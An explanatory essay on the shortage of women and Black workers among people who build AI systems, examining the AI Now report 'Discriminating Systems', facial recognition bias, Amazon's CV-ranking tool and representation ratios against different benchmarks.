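# The underrepresentation of women and Black workers in AI companies, and whom AI systems serve

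## How an AI system is built, and what it means for it to serve someone

Women and Black workers hold a smaller share of the jobs that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems than of the workforce as a whole, or of the people whom those systems affect. Many writers argue that this makes the products worse, because a narrow group builds systems that work less well for everyone outside it, or never builds what outsiders need. The best-known version of this argument is *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University. It describes bias among staff and bias in software as "two versions of the same problem". Sceptics reply that data, budgets and paying customers decide how a system turns out, regardless of who builds it.

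Both sides make a claim about cause and effect. The cause is a series of decisions by builders, meaning engineers and researchers as well as the product managers and executives whose choices shape a system. The effect is that the system "serves" or "fails" a group of people, and writers use those words to mean quite different things.

### Who decides what

The decisions are easier to see in a hypothetical product, a symptom-checking assistant that a company sells to clinics. A patient types a complaint into a phone, such as a tight chest and nausea since breakfast. The assistant asks a few questions, then gives a paragraph of plain advice and an urgency rating: stay at home, see a doctor this week, or go to hospital now. The clinics use the rating to decide who gets same-day appointments.

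Executives decide, with investors and likely buyers in mind, that the company will build a medical assistant for patients and not, for instance, an aid for people living with sickle-cell disease. They also decide what the assistant is for. Worried patients want to know whether to come in, while clinics may want fewer unnecessary visits. An assistant tuned to what clinics want will tell more patients to stay home.

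Engineers then need past cases for the system to learn from, and they use what is available, such as records from hospitals that agree to share them or messages from an older app. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) classifies the harms that can arise at each stage of this work. Data from smartphone apps undercount poorer and older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Medical data for a condition may cover only patients whom someone thought ill enough to examine further. Even in a representative sample, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population supplies only 5 per cent of the cases, so the model's predictions about them will be less certain. In ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, about 45 per cent of the pictures come from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1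 per cent from India. Systems that learn from it do worse on several categories, including "bridegroom", when the picture comes from Pakistan or India.

The hardest choice to notice is the target. The company wants the assistant to predict how badly a patient needs a doctor, and no hospital database has a column for that. It has columns for admissions, prescriptions and bills. The team must take one of these as a proxy label, a measurable quantity that the system learns to predict in place of the thing that matters. Suresh and Guttag mention the pain medication that a doctor prescribes as a proxy for the patient's pain. If doctors have prescribed less to women who hurt just as much, the assistant will learn that women hurt less. (A real American algorithm for allotting extra care went wrong over its proxy label.)

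Suresh and Guttag also use a story to show why the source of a fault matters. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the results improve. Her colleague has a model that rates women low as job candidates. He collects many more women's records, but nothing changes because the labels are ratings by human assessors and the new records have the same bias. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a precaution that would have helped him. Before choosing a target, a team can test several candidates for bias and check whether each one also predicts related outcomes. For the assistant, that might mean checking whether patients with a "stay at home" rating really do have fewer emergency admissions that week, among women as well as men.

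Because the assistant writes prose, the company also pays raters to judge it. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and these judgements are used to train the model further, as with the language models behind chatbots. Product staff write the raters' instructions and a contractor recruits them, but much still depends on how the raters themselves understand and judge language. They have to decide, for example, whether a blunt reply is better than a gentle one. When a patient writes that she has "sugar", an old expression for diabetes in the American South, the rater may or may not know what she means.

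Before release, technical staff test the assistant on cases held back from training and count the errors. They choose which errors to count, and whether to count them separately for women and men or for Black and white patients. A performance gap, meaning a difference in error rates between groups, stays hidden unless somebody splits the results by group, and splitting them doesn't always reveal it. Passi and Barocas point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) that test cases often get their labels in the same way as training cases, so the score measures how well a model predicts the label rather than the truth. For example, an assistant that has learned doctors' habit of underrating women's pain will score very well on those doctors' records.

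To release the system, the company has to choose a date, a price, which languages to support and a cut-off for urgent cases. The model outputs a probability, say 0.3 that a patient needs a hospital, and the screen turns red if that probability reaches the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off sends fewer people home with heart attacks but more people to emergency rooms with indigestion. In this company, product managers propose the cut-off and an executive approves it. Clinics then decide how to use the rating, and a receptionist may treat it as a suggestion or as an order.

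After that, support staff sort the complaints that come in, and a product manager ranks repairs against new features that might win another client. Patients who found the assistant useless and deleted it don't complain. Patients whom it wrongly kept at home may leave no hospital record either, in which case the next round of training data will omit them.

Real projects are messier than this sequence. For a study by Passi and Barocas, one of the two worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, collecting more than fifty interviews and 400 pages of notes. Their case concerns a subsidiary that sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan. A project manager wanted better "leads" so that dealers would keep paying. The business team decided that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Few dealers shared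 their lending decisions, so the team used credit scores instead, but the firm had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Because people in the trade held that loans come much more easily above a score of 500, the team reduced the task to separating people above 500 from people below it. The models did little better than chance for scores near 500, and the firm halted the project.

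Passi and Barocas found that the team rarely considered ethics explicitly when framing its problem. The clients' wishes and the data the firm happened to hold determined much of the framing. This was one failed project at one company, so it cannot show how common the pattern is, but it does show that people other than engineers can shape a system. The project manager and analysts had as much influence as the data scientists over what the system should predict, and the dealers, who were not on the staff, affected that choice by withholding their data.

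### Five senses of serving a group

Someone who complains that a system does not serve women, or Black patients, may mean any of these:

- Accuracy: the system works as well for members of the group as for anyone else.
- Allocation: they get a fair share of whatever it hands out.
- Problem choice: it deals with troubles that they have.
- Depiction: it portrays them fairly, and its answers reflect their values as well as other people's.
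- Proceeds: they share in the money and the jobs that come from making and selling it.

Accuracy, allocation and depiction are well established in research on algorithmic harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists quality-of-service, allocative and representational harms, alongside harms to personal relationships and to society. Quality-of-service harms include more than wrong answers. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) also counts the extra work that some people must do, such as a patient having to rephrase a complaint three times before the assistant interprets it correctly. The choice of which problems to work on and the question of who receives the proceeds fit these categories less neatly, perhaps because there is less to measure, since a product that nobody built has no error rate. West and colleagues consider both important, and want researchers to ask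 who benefits from a system and who gets to decide.

The symptom checker can be equally accurate for Black and white patients and still leave urgent Black patients less likely to get care. Suppose that 1,000 Black patients and 1,000 white patients use it in a month, and that 100 of the Black patients and 50 of the white patients need care the same day. In both groups it catches 90 per cent of the urgent cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 180 Black patients (90 rightly, 90 wrongly) and 140 white patients (45 rightly, 95 wrongly). The clinic has 160 appointments, gives 80 to each group, and draws lots among the flagged patients in that group. On average, 40 per cent of the urgent Black patients get an appointment, compared with about 51 per cent of the urgent white patients.

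People can disagree about what a fair share would be, and Suresh and Guttag set out some of the mathematical definitions. The system here fails "demographic parity", which requires it to flag both groups at the same rate, because it flags 18 per cent of one and 14 per cent of the other. It meets "equality of opportunity", which requires it to catch the same proportion of true cases in each group. Suresh and Guttag think group-independent predictions make sense in hiring but not in medicine, where sex and race can matter when interpreting a patient's symptoms.

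Failures of problem choice are harder to notice. If nobody at the company included menopause in the test set, the assistant could be equally good for women and men on every condition tested, and the results would show no performance gap.

How fairly an AI system depicts people is separate from how accurate it is. An assistant whose ratings are all correct might still word its replies to Black patients as though they were probably after drugs. Another might be courteous to everybody and miss heart attacks in women. Even a system that reproduces the world accurately may not give a fair picture of it. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies. No one can determine from data whether the results should show 5 per cent women, and Google chose to show more.

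The company could pass every test except the one on proceeds with no Black shareholders and no women above the rank of support agent. It could also hire widely and pay well while selling clinics a bad product.

### When being recognised is the harm

The accuracy sense of serving someone is hard to apply to police face recognition. The software compares a face with a database of police photographs. British forces use it on stills from security cameras after a crime, on live video of people walking past a van, and on an officer's phone to check who somebody is. For live video, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* splits accuracy into two rates. The true positive identification rate measures how often the system picks out a person who is on the police watchlist. The false positive identification rate measures how often it flags a person who is not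 on the list.

The older facial recognition software behind Britain's Police National Database had a much higher false positive rate for Asian and Black people than for white people, at least in some circumstances. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives rates of 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4 per cent for Asian subjects, 5.5 per cent for Black subjects and 9.9 per cent for Black women. The government has since chosen a replacement, and the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) describes settings at which the new software searches accurately with no significant variation between demographic groups. In November 2026, police inspectors wrote that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Guardian reporting relayed in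 Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

Suppose the repair works completely, so that, judged by accuracy, the system serves Black and white people equally well. Zoé Samudzi, a critic whom West and colleagues quote, denies that this is progress. In *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*, published in The Daily Beast, Samudzi responds to the usual argument that better software means fewer wrongful arrests. Samudzi argues that American prisons exist less to hold the right people than to maintain a pool of labour, so accuracy improves the tools of an unjust institution, and that hiring more Black programmers would not fix this. Malkia Cyril, in a statement that the campaign group MediaJustice reproduces, likewise held that "the goal should not be to improve the accuracy". *Police Use of Face Recognition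 Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the technology too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. The repair itself can also do harm. The AI Now Institute reports that collectors of face scans approached Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta and paid them with five-dollar Starbucks gift cards.

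A reader can see the difficulty without accepting Samudzi's theory of prisons. The person the symptom checker assesses is also the person who wants the answer. When a police camera scans a passer-by, the officer wants a match, but the passer-by may not.

A trial in Essex shows a problem with judging how well a system serves people by its accuracy. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past live police cameras in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The cameras identified about half of the people on the watchlist, and were significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than others. The force treated this as a possible bias against Black people and paused its deployments, though it later said it was ready to resume. A symptom checker would not be paused for being best at spotting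 heart attacks in Black patients. The size of the effect is uncertain. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the same software, it also performed best on Black men, but not by a statistically significant margin, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). The cameras in the Cambridge trial were also better at identifying men than women. Police use live cameras to find missing people as well as suspects, so a woman would be less likely to be identified whether they wanted to arrest her or help her.

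Equal accuracy also doesn't determine whom the police choose to scan. Ethnic minority people made up 24 per cent of those whom South Wales officers selected for phone scans in 2025, against about 7 per cent of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which again relays the Guardian. The numbers are small, 271 people in the year, and suspicion of a crime was among the most common reasons for a scan, but ethnic minority people were selected at roughly four times the rate of everyone else. Even with identical error rates, they would have about four times as many matches per person, both wrong and correct.

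Repairing the software looks well worth doing if we count only wrong matches. The old database's false positive rate for Black subjects was more than 130 times the rate for white subjects, and closing a gap like that would far outweigh a fourfold difference in scanning. These figures come from different systems, so this compares only their sizes. Wilding and Booth mention a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. But the repair would not change who gets scanned and correctly matched. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes American immigration agents who photograph people on the street and search their faces against government databases. A migrant in that position has little to gain from better software.

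Johnson and Johnson (2023), in *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, found that US police agencies with automated face recognition disproportionately arrest Black people. They blame a shortage of Black faces in training data, officers' faith in the software and officers' own biases. This finding is an association, and agencies that buy such software may differ from others to begin with. Johnson and Johnson still see value in the automation, though they think that no improvement can rule out racial profiling.

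Some of this disagreement is within the group. A Black woman whose violent former partner is on the watchlist benefits from a camera that recognises Black faces well. Her brother, whom officers keep stopping, may want the camera van gone. The Home Office counts more than 1,300 arrests from live facial recognition cameras in London between January 2024 and September 2025, including some for rape and domestic abuse. Its *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, found that 64 per cent supported police use and 11 per cent opposed it. Black respondents were significantly more likely to be opposed. Support was 81 per cent among people who trusted the police completely and 30 per cent among those who did not trust them at all. Even among people with no trust in the police, only 39 per cent were opposed.

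## What the 2019 AI Now report argued

West and colleagues quote Samudzi because they also doubt that a more accurate system is always better. Most people who cite their report, though, do so when discussing who builds AI systems, and they often attribute to it a simpler argument than the one it contains.

*Discriminating Systems* came out in April 2019, after a year-long pilot study that the three describe as the first stage of a longer project. It reviews existing research from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities, and includes no experiment or workforce survey of its own. Two of the three also worked in the industry, Whittaker at Google and Crawford at Microsoft. Whittaker had helped organise the walkout of November 2018, when 20,000 Google employees protested against the company's handling of sexual harassment.

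The 2019 AI Now report, *Discriminating Systems*, found a "diversity crisis" in AI companies and universities. It blames workplaces more than the pipeline (the supply of qualified candidates from school and university to hiring), because harassment, unequal pay and biased recruitment drive people out or keep them away. It argues that a narrow focus on "women in tech" tends to favour white women. It also calls for re-evaluating software that infers sex, race or character from faces.

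West and colleagues make twelve recommendations, eight of them about the workplace. They say companies should publish pay by race and sex, including bonuses and shares, and close the gaps for contract workers as well as employees. Companies should also publish the number of harassment and discrimination claims and how they responded, recruit beyond elite universities, and explain how they grade and promote people. They should appoint more people from underrepresented groups to senior posts and tie executives' rewards to hiring and keeping people from these groups. AI departments at universities and conference committees should also include more of them. The other four recommendations concern AI systems. West and colleagues want the public to know where organisations use AI and for what. They want tests before and after release, some by independent auditors, and research on bias that goes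 beyond technical fixes. They also want risk assessments to consider whether a system should be built at all.

### Where the figures come from

The much-repeated figure that women make up 18 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences comes from Element AI (2019), a Canadian software company that published a yearly survey of AI talent. It counted authors at 21 conferences in 2018. Its previous survey, reported by VentureBeat (2019), found that only 12 per cent of AI researchers were women, but it covered just three conferences, so the rise may reflect the wider count rather than more women. Spain had the highest share of women among the 2018 authors, at 26 per cent.

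The claim that more than 80 per cent of AI professors are men comes from the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about the field. According to Quartz's *New data show a huge gender gap in artificial intelligence* (2018), the count covered seven top universities in the United States and Europe, and the compilers judged each professor's sex from names and pictures. West and colleagues reject the World Economic Forum's more favourable estimate that 22 per cent of AI professionals are women, partly because the Forum inferred sex from first names on LinkedIn. The count of professors has some of the same weakness, although using names and photographs together probably leads to fewer errors than using names alone.

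The best-known company figures are that women make up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google. West and colleagues took these from a 2018 WIRED article, whose reporter counted the researchers on the companies' web pages. Such pages can be out of date, and they leave out people who build AI systems but aren't researchers. Still, the figures fit with what the companies published about their technical staff. Women held 22 per cent of technical roles at Facebook, according to Williams (2018), in *Facebook 2018 Diversity Report*, and 20 per cent at Google, according to Fortune (2017). AI research appears to have been more male than the rest of engineering at both companies.

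West and colleagues write that for Black workers "the picture is worse", and give figures of 2.5 per cent at Google and 4 per cent at Facebook and Microsoft. Unlike the previous figures, these are shares of all staff, including salespeople, recruiters and lawyers. *Google's Latest Report Shows It Still Hasn't Fixed Its Diversity Problem* (Bach, 2018) gives the 2.5 per cent as the share in Google's American offices. The 4 per cent in Microsoft's *Diversity and inclusion update* (2018) includes staff at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

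Among technical staff the shares were lower. Facebook's workforce was 4 per cent Black overall, but Williams reports 8 per cent in business and sales roles and 1 per cent in technical ones. At Google in 2017, Black employees made up 2 per cent of American staff and 1 per cent of technical staff, according to Fortune. Google's technical share for 2018 must also have been below the overall 2.5 per cent, because International Business Times' *Google Releases First Annual Diversity Report Since James Damore Incident* (2018) gives 5 per cent for non-technical staff. West and colleagues therefore understated their case by not quoting the companies' figures for technical staff, which are the relevant ones if what matters is who builds the systems.

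Even those would not isolate people who work on AI, and West and colleagues give no company's count of its Black AI researchers. Instead, they cite a recollection by Timnit Gebru, a computer-vision researcher and co-founder of Black in AI, that six of the 8,500 people at the field's main conference in 2016 were Black. Nobody can reliably count a crowd of that size by eye, but even ten times as many would have been less than 1 per cent of those attending.

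A later article, *This alliance aims to accelerate the adoption of inclusive, trusted and transparent AI worldwide*, misreports these numbers. It says the AI Now Institute found that "non-white engineers" make up less than 5 per cent of most major technology companies' workforces. That can't be right, since Bach reports that 36.3 per cent of Google's American staff in 2018 were Asian. The phrase about a diversity crisis reappears in *AI's Missing Link*, a brief on women in AI by the think tank interface.

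### The argument in five steps

People were arguing well before 2019 that a narrow group of builders makes narrow products. Crawford had written in the New York Times that AI "will reflect the values of its creators", a line that Digital Trends picked up. Kate Brodock made the same point in an article for programmers, under the heading "Diversity in, diversity out". She quoted Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google, who warned that without women and people of colour among the technologists "we will bias systems". Companies made similar arguments about their own workforces. Williams, Facebook's chief diversity officer, wrote that a more diverse workforce would better serve the needs of the company's users.

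None of them sets the reasoning out in full. It has five steps:

1. Women and Black workers are underrepresented among builders.
2. Builders notice and prioritise the needs of people like themselves.
3. This tendency shapes systems strongly enough to show in the results.
4. Systems therefore serve the absent groups less well.
5. Hiring more women and Black workers as builders would therefore improve the systems.

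Counting people can settle step 1, once everyone agrees whom to count and what to compare them with. Step 2 is a claim about psychology, and it can be true even if step 3 is false. Suppose an engineer on the symptom-checking assistant has endometriosis and wants the assistant to ask better questions about pelvic pain. If the hospital records hardly mention the condition and the clinics won't pay for the extra work, her interest won't change the product.

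Step 4 can also be true for reasons unrelated to steps 2 and 3. If the assistant works badly for women because of the doctors' records it learned from, any team would start with the same problem, whatever its makeup.

Step 5 is the one that matters to a company deciding what to do, and it requires more than the four before it. The newcomers must have enough influence to change decisions, and they must know or care about needs the others missed. A Black engineer from a wealthy family and a famous university may know as little as any colleague about what patients at a poor rural clinic need.

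### A shared cause or a direct one

West and colleagues trace bias among staff and bias in software to a single problem, the unequal distribution of power in society and in the industry. The same people are harmed at work and as users, while profit and efficiency go mainly to people who are already powerful and who tend to be white, educated and male. On this reading, reducing one bias does not by itself reduce the other.

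This explanation gives the make-up of the staff and the quality of the system a common cause, whereas in the five steps the first directly affects the second. The two explanations predict different results from hiring. Suppose a company's speech recogniser gets 6 per cent of men's words wrong and 12 per cent of women's, and one-tenth of its team are women. The company raises that share to half and changes nothing else. If the five steps are right, the women try the recogniser on their own voices, notice the problem and push for a fix, and the error rate for women starts to fall. If the common cause is the whole explanation, the rate stays at 12 per cent, because the company still buys the cheapest archive of recordings, most of them of men, and its executives still approve each release on the average error.

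A proper test of the two views has to vary the staff and hold the data, the budget and the managers' priorities fixed. If the company keeps the same team and buys recordings of more women, both views imply that the error should fall, so the result wouldn't distinguish them. Comparing companies doesn't distinguish them either. A company that treats women fairly may hire more of them and also pay for better recordings, and its product would then work better for women even if the women on the team did not contribute to the improvement.

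Both explanations could be partly true, and West and colleagues draw on both when they describe a "feedback loop" between workplaces that discriminate and tools that discriminate. In such a loop, hiring would have some effect on the systems after all, and the systems would affect who gets hired. On the institute's web page, West and colleagues go further and hold that tackling bias in systems requires tackling workforce diversity, and vice versa. Neither explanation implies this. Even if both biases share a cause, a company could correct a particular fault by replacing bad data, without hiring anybody. West and colleagues consider fixing individual biases by adjusting a system "an exercise in futility". That seems too strong, given the wrongful arrests that better face recognition could prevent.

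In public they sometimes came closer to arguing the five steps. In the abstract of a keynote talk with the same title, West treats systems that fail to hear women's voices or identify darker skin as reflections of the industry's lack of diversity. In USA Today, Jessica Guynn reported Whittaker as saying that AI can address the bias only by adding women, people of colour and other underrepresented groups. This is Guynn's paraphrase, but a newspaper reader would have understood it as the claim in step 5.

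West and colleagues are more doubtful about step 5. They ask whether a more diverse technical staff would necessarily solve the deeper problems, and conclude that the objective should not be simply to diversify "the privileged class of technical workers". They quote the media scholar Sarah Banet-Weiser, who thinks it important to have "bodies at the table" but doubts that their presence alone changes how the table works. The recommendations also separate biased systems from the workplace. The four on biased systems call for disclosure, testing, a wider range of academic disciplines and a willingness not to build a system, and none calls for hiring more women or Black workers. The eight on the workplace don't depend on step 5 either, because West and colleagues think discrimination needs urgent attention for what it does to the people it excludes, regardless of its effect on the products.

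### Amazon's CV-ranking tool

West and colleagues' first and most fully explained example is a program that Amazon built to rank job applicants. They cite a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project.

In 2014 Amazon began building a program to rate job applicants, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and place, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. They used ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. The program gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the program was not rating men and women evenly for software and other technical jobs. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's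 chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". The engineers made the models neutral towards these terms, but they couldn't guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

A model trained to predict who gets hired wouldn't learn to penalise the word "women's" merely because the records contain few women. Suppose they cover 900 men and 100 women, and recruiters hired 90 of the men and 10 of the women. Both groups were hired at the same rate, so the word wouldn't help predict who was hired. If recruiters had hired only 5 of the women, women would have been hired at half the rate of men, and the model would learn to penalise the word. A model that instead scores CVs by their similarity to earlier ones would mark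 down a women's chess club even if recruiters had been perfectly fair, because few earlier CVs mention one.

Dastin doesn't specify whether Amazon's models learned from hiring decisions or only from the CVs that people sent in. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, thinks a tool that looks for CVs like the old ones is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. West and colleagues attribute the discrimination to "Amazon's past hiring practices". That would be a fair conclusion if the models learned from hiring decisions, but if they learned only from the CVs, the fault could come from who applied.

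West and colleagues also simplify the end of the Amazon project, saying the company gave up because it could not be sure of removing the bias. Dastin reports that the tool also failed more generally, recommending unqualified people for all sorts of jobs and producing almost random results.

The case is weak evidence for the five steps. Dastin gives no figures on the sex of the Edinburgh team, and Amazon did not publish any for its technical staff, so nothing connects the fault to a lack of women among these builders. Amazon knew about the fault within roughly a year, but its engineers could not fix it. Six women on the team in 2014 would have had the same ten years of CVs to work with, though they might have tested for the fault on the first day or argued against the whole idea.

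It fits the common-cause reading much better. A long history of male dominance in the industry left few women in engineering jobs and also filled the archive with men's CVs. In a sense, the make-up of the workforce did produce the fault, since a decade of equal applications and equal hiring would have left different records. But it did so through the data, without anyone's sympathies or blind spots being involved, so step 2 played no part. Hiring more women would correct the fault only slowly, as new records replaced the old.

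The case also shows how a feedback loop could work. If 1,000 people, 200 of them women, apply for 50 jobs and all have an equal chance, about 10 women will be hired. If a tool halves each woman's chance relative to a man's, the number falls to between 5 and 6. The company then trains the next version on records in which women were hired at half the rate of men, and the new version learns the same preference. It is unclear whether anything like this happened at Amazon. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said that recruiters never relied on the rankings alone. Any such loop would have been weak, because the tool's results were nearly random.

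### Evidence and inference

The report's other cases are mostly evidence for step 4. Facebook's system for delivering advertisements showed lumber jobs disproportionately to white men, supermarket cashier jobs to women and taxi jobs to Black users, without the advertisers intending it. A widely used health-care algorithm enrolled white patients in extra care far more readily than equally sick Black patients. The Gender Shades study found that commercial software for classifying faces by sex was least accurate for darker-skinned women. When West and colleagues trace such faults to a source, it is usually the data. Only 7 per cent of the roughly 15,000 pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection for face recognition, show Black people. Its collectors used news photographs from the early 2000s, when the press mostly featured white men. Data for predictive policing reflected the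 practices of biased police forces. Newspapers and police forces made those choices before the staff of AI companies were involved, although the staff did choose to use the material.

The report has much less evidence for steps 2 and 3. West and colleagues document bad treatment at work in some detail, including a lawsuit by women at Microsoft, which had upheld only one of more than 100 complaints of sex discrimination. They also document faulty products from the same industry, and infer a link between the two from finding them together. That is poor evidence when nearly all companies in the industry have similar workforces. If men hold 85 or 90 per cent of the research jobs, men also built most of the systems that work well for women. West and colleagues never compare products from mixed teams with products from homogeneous teams, meaning teams whose members are alike in sex, race or some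 other stated trait.

Two of the report's examples come closer to linking who works at AI companies with whom their products serve. When outside researchers showed that Amazon's face-analysis service did worst on dark-skinned women, the company tried to discredit the work. West and colleagues see prejudice in this because both researchers were women of colour, but a company defending a product might have attacked any critic. The other example is a memo by Mark Luckie, who had left Facebook and accused it of failing both its Black employees and its Black users. His experience inside the company gives the memo some weight, but it is one person's account of one company. Neither the memo nor anything else in the report shows whether more Black engineers would have changed what Facebook built.

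## What underrepresentation means, and compared with whom

Whether women and Black workers are underrepresented among the people who build AI systems depends on the comparison group. Suppose women are 20 per cent of a company's engineers. That is less than half their share of the American workforce, slightly below their share of computer science students, and above the 15 per cent that West and colleagues reported for Facebook's AI researchers.

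A representation ratio is a group's share of the jobs divided by its share of a benchmark population, such as all workers, recent graduates or a product's users. A ratio of 1 means parity. At 0.5, the group holds half as many of the jobs as it would at parity.

### One workforce, several ratios

*High Tech, Low Inclusion*, a report by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), covers workers in 56 science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) occupations across all industries. Women were 22.6 per cent of these high-tech workers and 47.3 per cent of all American workers. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of 0.48, where 1 would be parity. Black workers were 7.4 per cent of high-tech workers and 11.6 per cent of all American workers, a ratio of 0.64.

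The 56 occupations include many people who never work on AI, and narrower counts give women lower ratios. Women were 18.6 per cent of software developers in 2024, according to Data USA's *Software developers*, a ratio of 0.39. In 2018 they were 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google, ratios of about 0.32 and 0.21.

A newer count of all workers changes little. In the third quarter of 2026, women held 47.4 per cent of American jobs and Black workers held 12.6 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*.

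Graduates are a very different benchmark. The Computing Research Association surveys university computing departments every year, and most respondents are at research universities. Its *Bachelor's Programs* reports that women earned 25.1 per cent of computer science degrees in 2024–25. Black students earned 3.6 per cent of all the degrees, or 5.2 per cent of those earned by US residents whose race was known. At doctoral level, *Doctoral Programs* reports 23.6 per cent for women and, among US residents of known race, 2.6 per cent for Black students.

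For a product open to everybody, the benchmark might be its users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, including seven in ten Asian adults and roughly half or fewer of Black, Hispanic and white adults. EMARKETER's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge* (2026) reports from the same research that 44 per cent of both men and women use ChatGPT, so women are about half of its users. If Black adults use chatbots at close to the average rate, they are probably around 12 per cent of chatbot users.

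The table divides the EEOC's two shares, 22.6 and 7.4 per cent, by each benchmark in turn.

| Benchmark | Women's share | Women's ratio | Black share | Black ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers (EEOC) | 47.3% | 0.48 | 11.6% | 0.64 |
| Employed people, third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 47.4% | 0.48 | 12.6% | 0.59 |
| Computer science bachelor's degrees, 2024–25 (Computing Research Association) | 25.1% | 0.90 | 5.2% | 1.4 |
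| Computer science doctorates, 2024–25 (Computing Research Association) | 23.6% | 0.96 | 2.6% | 2.8 |
| Chatbot users, 2026 (estimated from Pew Research Center) | about 50% | about 0.45 | about 12% | about 0.6 |

Women and Black workers are both well below parity in AI companies when compared with all workers or users. Compared with computing graduates, women are close to parity and Black workers appear overrepresented.

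Women's ratio against all workers, 0.48, is their ratio against graduates (0.90) multiplied by the ratio of their share of graduates to their share of all workers (25.1 ÷ 47.3, or 0.53). On these figures, most of the shortfall arises before anyone applies for a job. For Black workers, the corresponding ratios are 1.4 and 0.45, so the whole shortfall arises before that point.

That result is less reliable than it looks. Many high-tech workers have no computer science degree, so the numerator includes people the denominator leaves out. The survey also misses many of the universities where Black students earn their degrees. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Black Students Earned Less than Five Percent of Physics Bachelor's Degrees Awarded* puts Black students' share of all STEM bachelor's degrees in 2024–25 at 7.5 per cent. Against that figure the ratio is 0.99, which is parity rather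 than overrepresentation.

The ratio also depends on how the field is defined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader group of AI-related software degrees, including subjects such as computational mathematics, and finds that women earned 31 per cent of the doctorates in 2024. Using that figure would lower women's ratio from 0.96 to 0.73.

A fair benchmark for a whole workforce would average the graduating classes its members came from, because women's share of computer science degrees has changed over time. According to Poleg's *Women in Computer Science*, women earned 37 per cent of American computer science degrees in 1984, but their share later fell to just under 18 per cent before recovering to the low twenties by 2022. Women make up 18.6 per cent of software developers, which is 0.74 times their share of the class of 2025 but slightly more than their share of a class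 from the low point.

### Matching the benchmark to the question

Someone who wants to know whether a company hires fairly should compare its recruits with the people qualified for the jobs, or better still with those who applied. The comparison with all workers can be badly misleading here. Of the 1,909 computer science doctorates in the 2024–25 survey, departments recorded 14 as going to Black US residents. If two companies had each wanted to hire ten Black American doctorates from that class, at least one would have failed. (The 14 exclude Black students from abroad, because the survey does not record race for nonresidents, who earned half of the doctorates.)

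People who publish AI research are a sensible comparison group for AI research jobs. Women were 18 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences in 2018. By this measure, their share of research jobs was fairly close to parity at Facebook (15 per cent, a ratio of 0.83) but not at Google (10 per cent, a ratio of 0.56).

A qualified pool is an imperfect basis for comparison because somebody decides what counts as a qualification. Carnegie Mellon University used to require applicants to its computer science course to have programming experience. When it began to look for leadership experience instead, many more women enrolled, and West and colleagues report no drop in grades or test scores. A researcher who accepted the old requirement would have counted few women as qualified and found no unfairness.

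Someone who worries that builders will neglect certain people needs to compare the workforce with those people. Suppose 40 per cent of the patients at the clinics that buy the symptom-checking assistant are Black, and 5 per cent of the company's engineers are. Black engineers' representation ratio is about 1 compared with recent graduates and 0.125 compared with patients. The company may be hiring fairly and still have hardly anyone on the team who has been a patient at clinics like these. For police face recognition, the comparison group would be the people the cameras scan, rather than the system's users.

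If the complaint is about who gets well-paid jobs, the natural comparison is with all workers. Pointing to a shortage of Black computing graduates doesn't answer that complaint, because the shortage is part of what people are complaining about.

For small teams the ratio means little, whichever benchmark is used. If a company drew twelve people at random from the whole American workforce, the chance that none of them would be Black is about 23 per cent. If it drew them from the US residents who received that year's doctorates, the chance would be 73 per cent.

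### Discrimination and homogeneity

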